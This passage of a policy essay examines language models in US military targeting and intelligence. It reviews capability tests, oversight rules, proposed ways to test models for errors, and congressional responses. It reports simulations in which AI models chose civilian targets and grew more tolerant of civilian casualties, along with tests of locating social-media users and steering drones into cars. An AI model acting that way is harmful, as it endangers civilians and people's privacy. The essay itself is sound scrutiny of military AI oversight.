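In another test, models tried to find the home areas of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts. At least one model got within a kilometre for 135 of them. Anthropic judged 23 of these successes to be mostly lucky guesses, in which the model had worked out the city and given a point in the centre. An analyst who saw only the coordinates could not tell these guesses from answers based on a street name.

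The models are fast. In a third test, they had to match invented social media accounts that belonged to the same person. A typical case ran to 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess it. No people attempted the task, so the test can't show whether slower human work would have been more accurate.

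Anthropic also had models write software to steer a simulated drone into a car. Opus 5's software hit a brightly coloured parked car in 80% of launches, but a drab-coloured car in only 8%. No model consistently coped with camouflage, decoys or evasive driving. Maven has the same weakness in bad conditions, and an enemy can be expected to create such conditions on purpose.

An earlier experiment tested AI models' judgement about whom to strike. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute ran 90 simulated crises in 2025, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting for the countries involved. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also grew more tolerant of civilian deaths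 as a crisis went on, with Drinkall's index of expected civilian casualties per strike rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Those models are old now, and Drinkall used them without any of the adjustments a military would make. No human officers played the same scenarios. People escalate in war games too, and without human scores for comparison, there is no way to tell whether 0.90 civilian strikes per crisis is worse than what a tired staff would do.

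### The comparison nobody has published

Stanley argues for using humans and machines together. Each makes mistakes alone, he told a conference in May, but the right combination can "drastically reduce the errors", according to Breaking Defense. He may be right, but no adequate test of the claim is public. Such a test would need two groups of trained staff to work on the same targets from the same files, one with the language model and one without it, and someone who knew what was really in each building. The files would have to include outdated entries and missing facts, and the count would have to include the real threats each group missed as well as the wrong buildings it approved.

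A study comparing the two would have to be large, because errors are probably rare. Researchers would need about 4,700 targets in each group to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5% at the usual standard of statistical significance. The campaign in Iran had enough targets for that, but no comparison group that worked without AI.

Even if AI-assisted targeting proved more accurate per target, it could cause more mistakes in total by increasing the number of strikes. Suppose the old process produced 100 targets a day and got 1% wrong, and the new one produces 1,000 and gets 0.5% wrong. The military would then hit five wrong buildings a day instead of one. But if it would have struck the same 13,000 sites either way, only more slowly, the lower error rate would mean 65 wrong buildings instead of 130. The answer therefore depends partly on whether speed adds strikes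 or only brings them forward, and the evidence from Iran is mixed. Feldstein says the military uses these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, but O'Connor relays a report that by July Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer after a strike. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and AI that copies the current process can produce them faster. The school in Minab is the only widely known wrong target of this campaign. Mistakes less conspicuous than hitting a school full of children may never have come to light, so the actual record may be worse than one wrong target in 13,000, which would be remarkably good.

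## Whether government testing and oversight can find the errors

No published American rule appears to set an accuracy standard for a language model that helps people write intelligence reports or target folders. The existing rules either concern weapons or require agencies to test their AI but don't specify what counts as failing.

### Does the weapons directive cover a chatbot?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012. An update in January 2023 left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive applies to autonomous weapon systems and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

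The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires testers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to interfere with it. After a software change, they must repeat earlier tests to see whether it broke anything (regression testing). Autonomous weapons generally also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous ones do not.

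These rules would be sensible for a chatbot too, but the directive doesn't seem to cover a chatbot that summarizes forty reports about a warehouse, because such a chatbot doesn't fire weapons.

A language model that ranks targets inside Maven could arguably count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive lists identifying targets, prioritizing them and cueing them to an operator among such a weapon's functions. The model does some of this, and a Maven user can then order the strike from the same screen. But the directive describes these as functions of a weapon system, and Maven serves many weapons without clearly being part of any of them. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

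President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 and gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version since. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to ask how he would limit the risks of a revision that compresses testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. Those are good reasons to keep the tests for weapons, but a stricter directive with the same scope would still not cover the chatbot.

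### National Security Memorandum 25 and its successor

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and a framework that accompanied it addressed situations much closer to the warehouse case. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, and from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. For uses the framework classed as high-impact, agencies had to test the AI in realistic conditions and train its operators, though senior officials could grant waivers.

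The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". The strike in Minab happened more than three months earlier, and the false report about the Chinese ship, which circulated in the spring, almost certainly came before the repeal too. The rule about warning readers was therefore probably still in force when that report went out, apparently without a warning. Perhaps the analyst broke the rule, or perhaps someone reasoned that a report a person had handled wasn't based "solely" on AI. Either way, the rule didn't work, so its repeal probably changed less in practice than critics fear, though an inspector now has one fewer standard to hold anyone to.

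The new memorandum requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, and to test it. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". For a target folder, this means little until somebody decides what is required. One false claim in 100 and one in 100,000 could both pass. The memorandum leaves such details to later documents:

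| What is due | Who has to produce it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Updated Directive 3000.09 | Hegseth | 3 September 2026 |
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September 2026 |
| Faster purchasing of the most advanced models | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies | 3 October 2026 |
| Training on what AI can and can't do | The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
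| Standard methods for testing AI | The Pentagon, through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

The test methods matter most for finding errors, but the White House asked for them to be published only "where appropriate", so they may exist but be secret. The methods and the faster purchasing were due on the same day, so agencies could start buying models more quickly before anyone had tested them with the new methods.

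The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This clause is mainly meant to stop suppliers from interfering, but it could also help testers, who would know when a model had changed and when to test it again. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes the response to accidental malfunctions, but none of its published sections uses the term or requires anyone to report false answers.

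Readers disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption, and the privacy group EPIC criticized the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees new restraint, partly because of the testing requirement. Klare is right that this goes further than Trump's earlier AI orders, but how strict the requirement is depends on the tests used.

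### What a test would measure

To test a model for intelligence work, testers first need files for which the right answers are known. They could use old cases in which inspectors or troops later found out what was in a building. They could also invent files in which the crucial fact is missing, a record is out of date, two sources contradict each other, or an enemy has planted a lie. The model would then write a report on each file, and graders would compare the report with an answer key.

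Graders should first count the false claims in each report. Suppose a model writes 200 reports of 40 claims each, and graders find 16 false claims among the 8,000. One claim in 500 is false, but as many as 16 reports, or 8%, could contain a false claim. Graders should also record whether the model invented each false claim or copied it from an outdated file, because the remedies differ. They should give a misspelled surname much less weight than an error about a stockpile of rockets.

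A model could get a perfect score on that measure by writing nothing, so testers also have to count missed facts. If the answer key lists 2,000 facts that a competent analyst would include and the reports contain 1,900 of them, the model has missed 5%. In Minab the crucial fact was an analyst's note that a building had changed. A summary that left out such a note could get children killed even if every sentence in it were accurate.

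The third measure is calibration, or whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. American intelligence agencies already attach percentages to words in their reports (for example, "almost certainly" means 95 to 99%), so testers could check a model against the same scale. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gives its confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Errors expected at that confidence | Actual errors |
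|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 6 | 30 |
| 80% | 300 | 60 | 66 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 48 |

The model's confidence was off by only about 3 percentage points on average, but its highest-confidence answers contained five times as many errors as that confidence implied. A hurried analyst is least likely to check those answers.

Testers also have to repeat the test on the same files after each update. Suppose the old version made a serious error on 20 of the 200 files and the new one on 15. The new version might have fixed 12 of the old errors and introduced 7 new ones. That would be weak evidence of improvement, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 36% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The seven new errors also matter because analysts who had learned where the old version went wrong won't expect them.

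Testers need large samples to detect rare errors. If a commander wants 95% confidence that fewer than one report in 1,000 contains a serious fabrication, testers must check about 3,000 reports and find none. At half an hour per report, 20 people would need about two weeks to grade them.

All of this measures the model, not the people who use it. Shoker and Dorsey point out that companies mostly test models in controlled, static settings, which don't capture how operators behave under stress. The Pentagon could copy a method from airport security, where software occasionally shows screeners an image of a fictional weapon. In an exercise, testers could slip false reports about warehouses in among the others and count how many reach the commander.

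### Who would run the tests

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the people buying a weapon would not be the only ones evaluating it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46. The same staff oversee the testing of aircraft, ships and missiles, so few of them can be working on chatbots.

Stanley's office also tests AI, but it is responsible for promoting its use too, so it is partly judging its own work. It does have relevant experience, having hired Scale AI in February 2024 to develop ways of testing language models on military questions. In an exercise that ended around the start of 2025, the office had more than 200 clinicians and analysts, the kind of people who would use such models, look for faults in three that summarized medical notes and gave medical advice. They reported over 800 possible problems.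 The obvious next step would be a similar test with analysts and target folders.

Other offices that might catch errors have lost staff or never had enough. Most posts in the responsible AI office were empty in February 2026. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commands avoid harming civilians, shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, according to a department report that Shoker and Dorsey cite. In the same report, the department claimed that an AI assistant had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy, and nobody has independently verified even the time saved.

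Klare reports that an executive order of 2 June lets the NSA decide which advanced models count as "covered frontier models", whose developers can then volunteer them for government review before release. The review seems aimed mainly at cyber risks, and a model could pass it and still report rockets that don't exist.

The department doesn't appear to have published how many people test language models for its classified networks. The number matters more now that the department has eight suppliers for these models.

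### The senators' letter

One day after CNN's story about the Chinese ship, Kalaycı (2026), in *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı*, reported that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons had written to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The three are the senior Democrats on the Senate committees for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending. The senators cited the ship and the school in Minab, where public reports said that a targeting platform had relied on outdated data.

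The senators wanted inspectors general, officials who investigate agencies from within, to have unrestricted access to the records. According to IANS, they asked the inspectors to examine both incidents, find out whether AI-assisted targeting had failed in other serious, undisclosed cases, and make more of their findings public. They also criticized Hegseth's January strategy and the repeal of the Biden memorandum.

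The request about undisclosed cases is the most valuable part. Inspectors with clearances could count errors that never reached the press, as long as someone saved the questions, answers and source reports.

The senators' standard for analysis is harder to defend. They wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", particularly when the product may prompt military action against a nuclear-armed adversary. Analysts have never met that standard for human errors, and no test could show that they had met it for AI errors. Taken literally, it would rule out language models, though the senators accept that AI has a place in analysis. A more useful standard would require that the error rate is known and that a person has read the source behind any claim that could lead to the use of force.

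The DoD Office of Inspector General lists a joint evaluation of how the NGA integrated Maven, dated 10 February 2026, the day before the Reuters story. The report is classified, so the public can't tell whether it dealt with stale records. In May the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether the military followed the six phases of the targeting cycle in its strikes on suspected drug boats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* (2026). A similar review could examine whether the military followed them at Minab.

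These offices answer to the leaders they investigate, and their independence is under strain. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025. In a later letter to Hegseth, House Oversight Democrats cited reporting that his overhaul of military watchdogs had raised concern.

Neither Hegseth nor Clayton appears to have answered the senators publicly, and no inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry in response. On 29 October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the same two incidents in a letter to Trump that was mainly about his own use of chatbots. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

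They also raised record-keeping in their letter. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives wants agencies to keep AI inputs and results when they rely on them for decisions, but lets each agency judge when it has done so. An analyst's question about a ship's manifest may seem too minor to keep on the day it is asked, but may be needed as evidence a week later.

### Bills in Congress

Coons and Reed introduced a bill on 8 June, three months before their letter. It would require rigorous testing of AI-enabled weapons before deployment and let operators monitor and switch off autonomous systems, according to Office of Senator Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026). It would also require impact assessments for other high-risk AI, but the purpose of these would be to protect civil liberties. The testing rule might not cover a chatbot that writes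 intelligence reports, just as the directive does not.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would instead put duties on the suppliers. It covers companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate.

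That would help with theft and sabotage, but less with false answers on a classified network. The supplier may never see those answers, and the analysts who do are not the ones required to report them.

The defence bill is a more likely route to a binding rule, because Congress passes one every year. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess its AI models, and set a June 2027 deadline for a department-wide framework. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, so the department may adopt several generations of them before the framework exists.

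By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense authorization bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). That version also contains the year's intelligence authorization act, so a single law can set rules for both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

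### Can a test be fast enough?

Pentagon officials object that slow approval also leads to deaths. If a drone kills soldiers while a working defence is waiting to be tested, the delay is partly to blame. In October a spokesperson for the department's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. The remark was about weapons, not chatbots, but it expresses the general objection well.

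Delay is a strong objection to long tests but a weak one to short tests. Suppose a new model would save two lives a week. A six-month approval would then lead to about 52 deaths the model could have prevented, and a five-day test to one or two. If one in ten five-day tests found a fault that would have killed 20 people, each test would prevent two deaths on average, slightly more than its delay would cause.

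A five-day test is plausible for an update but not for the first model, because building the files and the answer key could take months. Testers can then reuse them for each update. A model can work through 3,000 files overnight, and graders can focus on reports where the new version's claims differ from the old one's. The test can run while technicians complete the security checks for the classified network. The old model stays in use until the test ends, though offices that write travel forms don't need to wait for the test.

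If testers reuse the files, developers who learn what is in them can tune a model to pass without making it more accurate. Testers would therefore have to replace some of the files regularly.

Testing can also continue after deployment, as Hegseth wants, without depending on operators to notice errors. An inspector could pick 50 finished reports at random each week and trace every claim to its source. At an hour per report, that is slightly more than one full-time job. If 2% of reports contained a false claim, and the inspector recognized every one, the inspector would find at least one in about 64% of weeks and have about a 98% chance of finding one within four weeks. The Pentagon would then have an error rate for real work. The inspector would probably have missed the report about the Chinese ship, though, because a random sample of 50 reports out of thousands will seldom include the one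 that leads to planes being launched.
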